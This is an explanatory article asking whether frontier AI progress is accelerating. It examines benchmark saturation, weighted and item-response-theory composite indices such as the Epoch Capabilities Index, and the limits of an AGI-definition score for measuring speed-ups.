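# Is Frontier AI Progress Accelerating? What Composite Capability Measures Show

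## What would it mean for AI progress to be accelerating?

Frontier AI progress is the improvement over time in the most capable AI models, meaning those that set a new record score when released. In recent years most of these have been large language models, which learn to predict the next word across huge amounts of text and can then answer questions, write code and solve problems. Nobody disputes that these models are improving, but whether they are improving at a faster rate is a separate question. The answer affects how long governments, companies and everyone else have to prepare for what comes next. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives another reason to ask. Some people argue that AI systems able to automate AI research would go on to improve themselves, and one sign of this would be measured ability rising faster than before.

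### The models

Long-term comparisons usually follow OpenAI's GPT series because its numbered generations go back several years. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion, as Brown, Mann and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-4 came in March 2023, and OpenAI did not disclose its size in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-5 came on 7 August 2025. It combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picks between them, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025).

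Reasoning models were the main change in method during this period. Starting with o1 in September 2024, developers used reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) to make models work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. This gave developers a second way to raise scores, besides building larger models.

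OpenAI's newest generation by number is GPT-6 Astra, which debuted on 3 September 2026 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). On 17 November, OpenAI replaced it at the top of its range with GPT-6.2 Astra. The main rival is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and Google competes with its Gemini series. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work.

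### Benchmarks and why they wear out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score models, usually by the percentage they answer correctly. One of the best known is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert-level accuracy at about 89.8%.

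GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU after extra training on question-answering data. The largest version of GPT-3 reached 43.9% when given a few worked examples, while three smaller versions did no better than guessing. Scores then rose sharply. OpenAI reported 70.0% for GPT-3.5, an intermediate model, and 86.4% for GPT-4. By September 2024, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, had reached 88.0%, and two versions of o1 had reached 90.8% and 92.3%, leaving little room for further improvement on the test.

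A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer distinguish them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues measure this in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the standard error of that gap, which is the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is that ratio, so it approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to its standard error. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher, meaning that first and fifth place were less than about 0.6 standard errors apart. Among benchmarks no more than two years old, 43% were saturated. The top models can also have similar scores that are all low, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, and a new kind of model may end it. Because the index depends only on the gap and its standard error, a high value does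 not by itself show that models have mastered the task.

Epoch AI points out that two models of different ability may both score 0% on a benchmark, or both score 100%. As ability grows, the score follows an S-shaped curve, flat at either end and steep in the middle. The benchmark distinguishes between models only in the middle, and models now pass through that range quickly.

This is a serious problem for measuring the pace of progress with a single test. The MMLU scores above rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-2 to GPT-3, 15 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and 3 or 4 from GPT-4 to o1, depending on the version of o1. These figures are rough because the test conditions varied somewhat. The slowdown after GPT-4 came largely from the top of the S-curve rather than from a near-halt in AI progress in 2024. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, OpenAI reported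 an average of 12% for GPT-4o and 74% for o1.

Picking an easier or a harder test does not help either. On one of the benchmarks that OpenAI used for GPT-2 in 2019, which asks for missing common nouns in passages from children's books, GPT-2 already scored 93.3%, against 96% for humans. That leaves almost no room to measure seven years of later models. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of 48 extremely hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, is at the other extreme. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro, the strongest version of GPT-5, solved 13% of them, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of the set, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The revision makes that score not strictly comparable with the other two, but models clearly went from solving few of the problems to solving nearly all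 of them within about a year. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would presumably both have scored zero, so the test would not have shown the difference in ability between them.

No single benchmark is both easy enough to measure GPT-2 and hard enough to distinguish between the models of late 2026, so researchers build composite indices, which merge many benchmarks into one score.

### Level, rate and acceleration

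Even if such a score exists and we trust it, we still need to define "accelerating". The level is the score at a given date, the rate is the gain in score per year, and acceleration is a change in the rate. But people use the word for several different patterns, and a small invented series of yearly record scores is enough to show how they differ.

| Pattern | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
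|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rate | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Level shift | 100 | 110 | 120 | 145 | 155 | 165 | 175 |
| Single change of slope | 100 | 110 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 | 200 |
| Rate that keeps rising | 100 | 110 | 123 | 139 | 158 | 180 | 205 |

A level shift is a one-off jump in score that need not change the later rate of gain. In the table, the score rises by 25 instead of 10 between years 3 and 4, then goes back to rising by 10 a year. From year 4 on, the series stays 15 points above the steady one.

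The slope of a fitted line is the gain per year. With a single change of slope, the yearly gain in the table rises from 10 to 20 points after year 3 and stays there. Strictly speaking, progress accelerated only once, when the slope changed. Since then it has continued at a faster but constant rate, and the lead over the steady series grows by 10 points every year.

In the last row, the yearly gains are 10, 13, 16, 19, 22 and 25. Progress speeds up every year rather than at one particular date. This is the only row in which progress is still accelerating in year 7.

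The distinction matters most for forecasts. Extending each row to year 10 by its own rule gives 190 for the steady series, 205 for the level shift, 260 for the single change of slope and 298 for the ever-rising rate. Yet the last two rows are never more than 5 points apart in the first seven years, and they are equal in year 6. Real scores vary by a few points for many reasons, so seven years of real data could easily fail to show whether the growth rate rose once or is still rising.

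A level shift can also be mistaken for acceleration. In the level-shift row, the average gain rises from 10 points a year between years 1 and 3 to 17.5 between years 3 and 5, which might suggest that progress nearly doubled in speed. Between years 4 and 7, however, the average gain is 10 points a year, the same as the old rate. Both calculations are correct, but the first spreads a single jump over two years, which makes it look like a faster rate.

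The patterns can also occur together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), for instance, found that the best fit for reasoning models included both a jump and a steeper slope.

### Generations and calendar time

Pace can be expressed as gain per year or gain per generation. People use gain per generation when they ask whether GPT-5 was as big a step as GPT-4. The two measures can lead to different conclusions because the time between generations varies so much. In the table below, the months come from the release dates, but the other two columns are invented. One assumes that every generation adds 30 points, and the other assumes that ability rises by a constant 12 points a year.

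| Step | Months between releases | Gain per year if every step adds 30 points | Gain per step if ability rises 12 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 15 | 24 | 15 |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 | 11 | 34 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 12 | 29 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 28 | 13 |

If each model generation brought an equal gain, progress measured by calendar time would appear to slow and then speed up. If progress were constant per year, GPT-6 Astra would show less than half the gain of GPT-5, even though nothing had slowed down. Both columns are hypothetical, and they illustrate how much of an apparent speed-up or slowdown can come from the choice of unit.

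Acceleration is better measured over calendar time than by model generation, because a generation is largely a naming decision. The technology site 9to5Mac lists GPT-5.1 in November 2025, GPT-5.2 in December, and more versions before GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI could have given any of these intermediate versions a new whole number. It gave o1 no GPT number at all, although o1 introduced the biggest change of method between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A new generation also does not always extend the frontier. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra only tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the composite index of Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models.

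More frequent releases can also make progress over calendar time seem to accelerate. If the best model inside a laboratory improves steadily by one point a month and the laboratory releases a model once a year, the public record falls up to 12 points behind, and about 6 on average. If the laboratory switches to a release every three months, the average lag drops to 1.5 points. The public record catches up by 4.5 points during the switch, which looks like faster progress even though the underlying rate hasn't changed. In one version of its analysis, Epoch AI guards against this effect by drawing a straight line from each record to the next instead of holding the score flat until a new model beats it.

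### Three claims to keep apart

When people say that AI progress is accelerating, they may mean that it has been faster since about 2024 than it was before. A single increase in slope would be enough to make this true, but a one-time jump in capability of any size would not be enough alone, because the rate of progress would be the same after the jump as before it.

They may instead mean that progress is still speeding up. This is a stronger claim than saying progress has been faster since 2024, because it requires the rate to have kept rising after 2024, as in the last row of the invented scores. The evidence for it has to come from the period since the bend. Comparing 2026 with 2022 is not enough, since a trend that bent only once would also show a faster rate in 2026.

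Or they may mean that progress is speeding up across abilities in general. A composite score can't establish this on its own, because it can also rise faster when a few abilities surge and the rest improve at their old pace. Epoch AI warns that the measures on which it found a speed-up lean heavily on mathematics and programming. Both fields have answers that a computer can check automatically, which makes them natural targets for the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. Progress on tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

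## How are many benchmarks combined into one capability score?

The simplest composite index is a weighted average of a model's benchmark scores. Its creators choose the benchmarks and decide how much each one counts. A more elaborate index estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, so it can compare models that have no benchmarks in common.

### Weighted averages

Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average for its Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine components in four categories for version 5.0.1, with each category making up a quarter of the total.

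| Category | Component | What the model has to do | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produce files for long business projects | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Automate work across several business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answer questions from long documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Change the code of open-source projects | 15% |
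| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Complete tasks in a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Complete scientific tasks in a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solve research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Recall facts (10%) and avoid making them up (5%) | 15% |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answer very hard exam questions | 10% |

Most of these benchmarks produce a percentage. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is also used in chess to rank players by their results against each other. To turn the rating into a score, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. GPT-5.5 on its medium setting has a rating of 1,000 by definition, so it gets a quarter of the 15 points available.

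The total score is the average of the four category scores. For example, Sebastian Raschka, who keeps an online gallery of language models, lists Mistral Large 4's category scores as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. Their average is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0.

Anyone can check an average like this, and it is useful for choosing between models on sale today. But the weights are a judgement, since no measurement shows that AA-Briefcase should count three times as much as GDP.pdf. Artificial Analysis also uses different weights for other purposes. For example, its *Capability Indexes Methodology* gives knowledge work done by AI agents 30% of the finance and accounting index, and business knowledge 25%.

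Comparing scores over time is a bigger problem, because the components have to change as models master them. For version 4.0, Artificial Analysis replaced three tests that the top models had largely mastered, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks to harder business tests*. Each replacement changes what the total measures. On 31 May 2026, under version 4.0, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61, GPT-5.5 scored 60 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored 54, according to lmlearning.cn's copy of the leaderboard, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). Sixteen days later, Artificial Analysis launched version 4.1, under which the same three models scored 56, 55 and 43.

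The scores fell within two weeks because the tests changed, not because the models got worse. We can't fix the series by adding a constant to the new scores, since Claude Opus 4.8 would need 5 points and Kimi K2.6 would need 11. The new tests widened the gap between those two from 7 points to 13. Grading also affects scores. In August, Artificial Analysis reported a slight rise after it upgraded the models that mark the answers.

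Artificial Analysis could in principle run every old model on the newest components. That would make all the scores comparable, but the earliest models would get close to zero on nearly all of them, as they would on FrontierMath.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Schools have a similar problem when students in different years sit different exams, because 70% on a hard paper may be a better result than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions at the same time.

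Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI models. Three of the five authors worked at Epoch AI and two at Google DeepMind, which funded the research. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The predicted score rises with capability along the S-shaped curve σ, approaching 100% without reaching it. The slope α sets how sharply it rises. The curve is steep when a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because a model that can solve one can solve most of them, and shallow when their difficulty varies widely.

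Classical item response theory uses data on whether each student answered each question correctly. Ho and colleagues used the overall score on each benchmark instead, because developers often don't publish results for individual questions. This let them include far more benchmarks, but it has a drawback discussed below.

None of the C, D or α values are known in advance. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. "Close" here means least squares: the computer minimises the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and observed scores. It also adds a small penalty for large values, which statisticians call regularisation. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* writes out the full quantity, with M for the number of models and B for the number of benchmarks:

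sum of (predicted − observed)² + 0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) × (sum of all α², D² and C²)

The penalty is useful when a model has perfect scores. The curve never reaches 100%, so without a penalty, raising that model's estimated capability would always improve the fit, and the estimate would never settle on a value.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate 253 values, or roughly five scores per value. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. To keep the benchmarks well connected, the researchers dropped any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. Most of their data came from 2023 or later, and they consider the estimates for earlier models much less reliable.

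### Comparing two models that share no test

A small invented example shows how the method fills the gaps. Three models take two tests, but only the middle model takes both.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – |
| Middle | 90% | 20% |
| New | – | 80% |

We can rearrange the formula to get the distance between a model and a test. If p is the score, then C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, so a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. For simplicity, we assume that both tests have a slope of 1 and that the easy test has a difficulty of 0.

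Old scored 50% on the easy test, so its capability is also 0. Middle scored 90%, which puts its capability at ln(9) = 2.20. On the hard test, Middle scored only 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, so that test's difficulty is ln(4) = 1.39 above Middle's capability, at 3.58. New scored 80% on the hard test, so its capability is another 1.39 higher, at 4.97.

New is therefore 4.97 units ahead of Old, even though they never took the same test. The formula also fills in the two empty cells, predicting that Old would score about 3% on the hard test and New about 99% on the easy one. We could not learn much about the distance between them from either test alone.

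The comparison is only as reliable as the link, which here depends on a single model, Middle. If Middle had scored 95% on the easy test instead of 90%, the estimated capabilities of both Middle and New would be 0.75 higher. An increase from 50% to 55% would raise them by only 0.20. Scores near the top of a benchmark therefore give much less precise estimates of capability. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified calculation on Epoch AI's scale, in which a score of 50% on a hard mathematics test gives an estimate of 161.6 ± 0.75, while 95% gives 176 ± 4.

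The slopes also have to come from somewhere, and I've simply assumed them here.

A real fit estimates the slopes from models that took both tests. Suppose a fourth model scores 94.7% on the easy test, which gives it odds of 18 to 1, double Middle's 9 to 1. If its odds on the hard test are also double Middle's, for a score of 33%, the two slopes are equal. If its odds there are four times Middle's, for a score of 50%, the hard test's slope is twice as steep, and New's lead over Middle shrinks from 2.77 units to 1.39 even though neither model's scores have changed.

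### Zero, units and anchors

The easy test's difficulty of 0 in the example was an arbitrary choice. If we add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, the differences between them stay the same, and so do all the predicted scores. We can also double every capability and difficulty and halve every slope without changing any predictions. We therefore can't determine from the scores alone where zero lies or how large a unit is.

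Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero point and unit by giving WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, had 2.65.

Epoch AI's public version of the method, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses two models as anchors instead. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one unit equals about 24 ECI points (20 / 0.84). The conversion is approximate, partly because the anchor is GPT-5 on its medium setting, according to a reply under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The results are still close to the ECI values that Epoch AI published in 2026, before it changed its method in November.

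| Model | Capability in the paper | Converted to ECI | Published ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 125.0 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 126.7 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 129.0 | 128.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.81 | 130 | 130 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 150 | 150 |

Because the index's zero point is arbitrary, GPT-5's 15% higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only differences between scores are meaningful. The size of a yearly gain in points is also arbitrary, but the ratio between two yearly gains is not, since stretching the scale stretches both equally. The index can therefore be used to study acceleration, as long as the S-curve fairly describes how benchmark scores rise with ability.

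*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that Anthropic, which calculates its own version of the ECI, at first anchored the score of 130 to the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024 instead of the original, a mistake it later corrected. The paper puts the updated model at 1.97, which is 0.68 units below GPT-5. If GPT-5 stays at 150, the mistake raises the value of a unit from about 24 points to about 29. Every gain then looks almost a quarter larger, but a trend that doubled its slope would still show a doubling.

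How much a model's benchmark score changes with each ECI point depends on the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty: WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates models more sharply than WeirdML, but over a narrower range of ECI scores.

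### The current Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combined 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's overview. Epoch AI runs some of these tests itself and takes other results from independent leaderboards and developers' own reports. Developers may report only their best results, and Epoch AI says its own tests reduce this bias because it publishes the results regardless of outcome. The ECI excludes Elo-style rankings because its formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

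A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index. A model that scores 99% on three old tests and 1% on a new one doesn't qualify, because those scores show little except that its capability lies somewhere in the wide gap in difficulty between the old tests and the new one. Once a model qualifies, its scores outside the 10–90% range count too.

On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. The new method produces many sets of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that are all plausible given the scores, rather than a single best set. A model's published ECI is its average across those sets, and the 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that Epoch switched to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly.

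The new method also treats errors differently. Least squares counts an error of five percentage points the same anywhere on the curve. In the Bayesian version, Epoch AI assumes that scores vary most around 50% and less towards either end. If a benchmark's typical error is 10 percentage points in the middle, it is 6 at an expected score of 90% and 2 at 99%. Very high scores can therefore strongly affect the result, so it matters how perfect scores are handled. The method can't use exactly 100%, so Epoch AI enters it as 99.9%. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% corresponds to a capability 33 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to 22 points. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the index.

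Epoch AI still uses least squares for its separate indices of mathematics and software engineering. Their uncertainty intervals come partly from bootstrapping, in which a computer draws a random sample from each model's scores, allowing repeats, and refits the model's capability. It does this thousands of times to measure how much the estimate varies.

The intervals are wide compared with the gaps between rival models. Before the November switch, Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 (interval 159.0 to 164.9) and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8). GPT-4's interval spanned more than nine points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no interval because its score is 130 by definition. Any uncertainty about the anchors is included in the other models' intervals.

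Old scores can also change, because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together. One new result can change the estimated difficulty of a test and, through it, the estimated capability of every model that took the test. In the invented example, the fourth model's result changed the estimated difficulty of New. Estimates for new benchmarks are especially likely to be revised, because almost every model does badly on them at first. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason.

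So scores can show a trend only if they come from the same fit. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra its score of 166 in September, before the change of method. The gap between the two scores therefore mixes a difference between models with a difference between fits.

### How well one number predicts the scores

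The formula gives each model a single number for capability, which assumes that a model that is better at mathematics is always better at coding, vision and everything else. This assumption is plainly false, but it might be close enough. To check, Ho and colleagues compared the predicted scores with the real ones using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for. The average R² was 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. The formula had been fitted to these same scores, so the R² values measure how well one number summarises known results. Predictions of new results would probably be somewhat worse.

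A further check compared the capability scores with the time horizon, which was not an input to them. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. The research organisation METR measures it on software tasks. The capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison, the median benchmark accounted for 62%.

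Benchmarks also tend to rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) likewise reports strong positive correlations between 14 benchmarks across 39 models. Psychologists found the same pattern in human test results over a century ago and called the common factor g, for general intelligence.

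Some of this agreement comes from the passage of time. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates well with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, a model from 2026 beats one from 2022 at almost anything, so scores on unrelated skills rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations for this reason. A single number can therefore track progress over several years quite well and still be a poor guide to which of two current models is better at a particular job.

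### What one number leaves out

The prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than Ho and colleagues would have predicted from its overall capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Greg Burnham looked for such patterns in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then another that captures the most of what remains. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. The weights he lists for it are all positive, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model that scores high on it generally does well across the benchmarks. The ECI measures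 roughly this first component.

The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. It had large positive weights on tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work on its own, and negative weights on video, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI. Burnham filled in many missing scores using those of similar models, so the exact sizes of the components are uncertain.

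Later results are consistent with this. In May 2026, Alexander Barry of Epoch AI reported that most generations of Claude had done better on software engineering than their general ECI implied, and worse on mathematics, though the mathematics gap might be closing. GPT-6 Astra had the opposite profile in September, scoring 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, compared with a general score of 166.

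Burnham offers two possible reasons why the first component dominates. Models may have a single underlying ability, so raising it improves them at everything. Or they may have many unrelated abilities that rise together because customers want them all and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark scores look nearly the same either way. Burnham sees the Claude pattern as weak evidence for many separate abilities, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also produce exceptional results in advanced mathematics.

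The number of components is still in dispute. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one earlier study of language models that found a single general factor and another that found three. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used four in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026): abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. Its model predicted left-out scores much better than a single number did. But it also included human test-takers, who find many abstract puzzles easy and scientific questions hard, whereas AI models often show the reverse. A single scale is bound to fit that mixture poorly. Only 6% of the score table was filled, and the researchers had to add assumptions about which humans outperform which and about newer models improving on older ones before the calculation settled on one set of axes.

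Because one number doesn't describe a model perfectly, the mix of benchmarks affects the result by implicitly giving some skills more weight than others. Suppose a model performs at level 2 on coding and level 1 on mathematics. With one test of each kind, both with difficulty 1.5 and the same slope, its fitted capability is 1.5. Splitting the mathematics test into two equally hard halves and entering them separately lowers the fitted capability to about 1.34, even though the questions and answers haven't changed. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, which comes from using whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

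## What do scores for general intelligence show?

The mix of benchmarks in an index like the ECI depends largely on which tests people happen to have built. Another approach is to decide first which abilities make up general intelligence, then test a model on each. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. A model that meets this definition scores 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

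### Ten domains from the study of human abilities

The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, named after three psychologists. For about a century, psychologists have given people many different tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory arranges the results in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

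Hendrycks and colleagues turned the middle layer into ten domains worth 10 points each. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of their co-authors, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the two lists and finds that the AGI score leaves out six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, but keeps sight and hearing.

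| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a long film | 2 | 4 | 2 |
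| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | **30** |

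### How a model earns points

The AGI score is based on a long list of tasks with examples, and some tasks also have a pass mark on an existing test. Unlike the usual benchmark, it has no fixed set of questions. A person can test a model on the tasks by hand and add the best tests available at the time.

General knowledge has five areas worth 2 points each. To earn the points for common sense, a model must score above 85% on one benchmark and above 80% on another, without web search. It gets no partial credit. The science score is based on Advanced Placement exams, which American high-school students take in college-level subjects. The top mark of 5 often puts a student in about the top fifth. A model earns 1 point for a 5 in physics, chemistry or biology, and 2 points for a 5 in any two of them. A 5 in the third adds nothing, because the aim is to check for a good knowledge of science, not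 of every subject. The popular culture test is less formal. In one example, the tester plays the start of "White Christmas", stops before the last word of the title and asks what the singer says next.

In each of five areas of mathematics, a model can earn 1 point for basic ability and another for proficiency. A score above 95% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, is enough for both arithmetic points, provided the model hasn't memorised the answers. An essay mark of 4 out of 6 on the GRE, an American exam for applicants to graduate school, is enough for all 3 writing points.

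Pass marks make the score coarse. A model could improve from 10% to 80% on one of the common-sense benchmarks without raising its overall score, then add 2 points to that score by improving from 84% to 86%.

### Where the 30 points came from

Reasoning gained the most, rising from 0 to 7 points. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe). It got half marks for induction and none for adapting to rules it must infer from feedback. Mathematics and auditory processing each gained 6 points.

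Scores in three domains didn't change. Both models earned 3 points for speed because they read, write and calculate quickly, but they were slow at the other speed tasks or couldn't do them at all. Both produce ideas fluently from what they know, but lost all 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (made-up facts). Long-term memory storage is the only domain in which both models scored zero. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain that developers freeze a model after training, so it can't learn anything lasting from the people who use it. Adam Khoja also co-authored the AGI paper.

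By our count, 12 of the 30 points came from pictures and sound: 4 in visual processing, 6 in auditory processing and 2 in the parts of working memory that use images or mix images with sound. GPT-4 scored zero on all of these because, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, it could not perceive images or process audio. The zeros partly reflect which product they scored, since OpenAI's technical report describes GPT-4 as accepting images, a feature the public did not get at launch.

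Adding sight and hearing to a chatbot is more like a one-time jump than a faster rate of progress, because later models can see and hear better but can't gain these abilities again. The other 18 points came from reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and general knowledge, where further gains are more likely to continue earlier progress.

### Does the score show a speed-up?

GPT-5 came out 2.4 years after GPT-4 and scored 30 points higher, a gain of 12.5 points a year. GPT-3 has no published AGI score, but it can't have scored below zero, so GPT-4 scored at most 27 points higher than GPT-3. GPT-4 came out 2.8 years after GPT-3, so that gain was at most 9.7 points a year. Progress on this scale therefore became at least 29% faster.

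We should be wary of this conclusion because we can reach it without testing GPT-3. For the earlier pace to have matched the later one, GPT-3 would have needed a score of about −8%. The scale stops at zero, so it would show acceleration even if the models had improved steadily. Similarly, a calculus exam would show children learning nothing between 6 and 12 and a great deal between 12 and 18.

The same problem arises within individual domains. GPT-4 scored zero in reasoning, vision, hearing and memory storage, so the scores don't capture any progress in these domains from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but they do capture progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 once it passes a threshold. These four domains account for 17 of the 30 points gained from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Without them, GPT-4 has 27 points and GPT-5 has 40, a gain of 5.4 points a year. The gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in the six remaining domains could have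 been anything up to 9.7 points a year. If GPT-3 would have scored less than about 12 points in those six domains, progress in them slowed after GPT-4.

This second calculation is biased in the opposite direction, because it keeps only the domains in which GPT-4 already did well, and GPT-5 reached the maximum score in two of them. But it shows that the guaranteed speed-up depends entirely on the domains in which GPT-4 got the minimum score.

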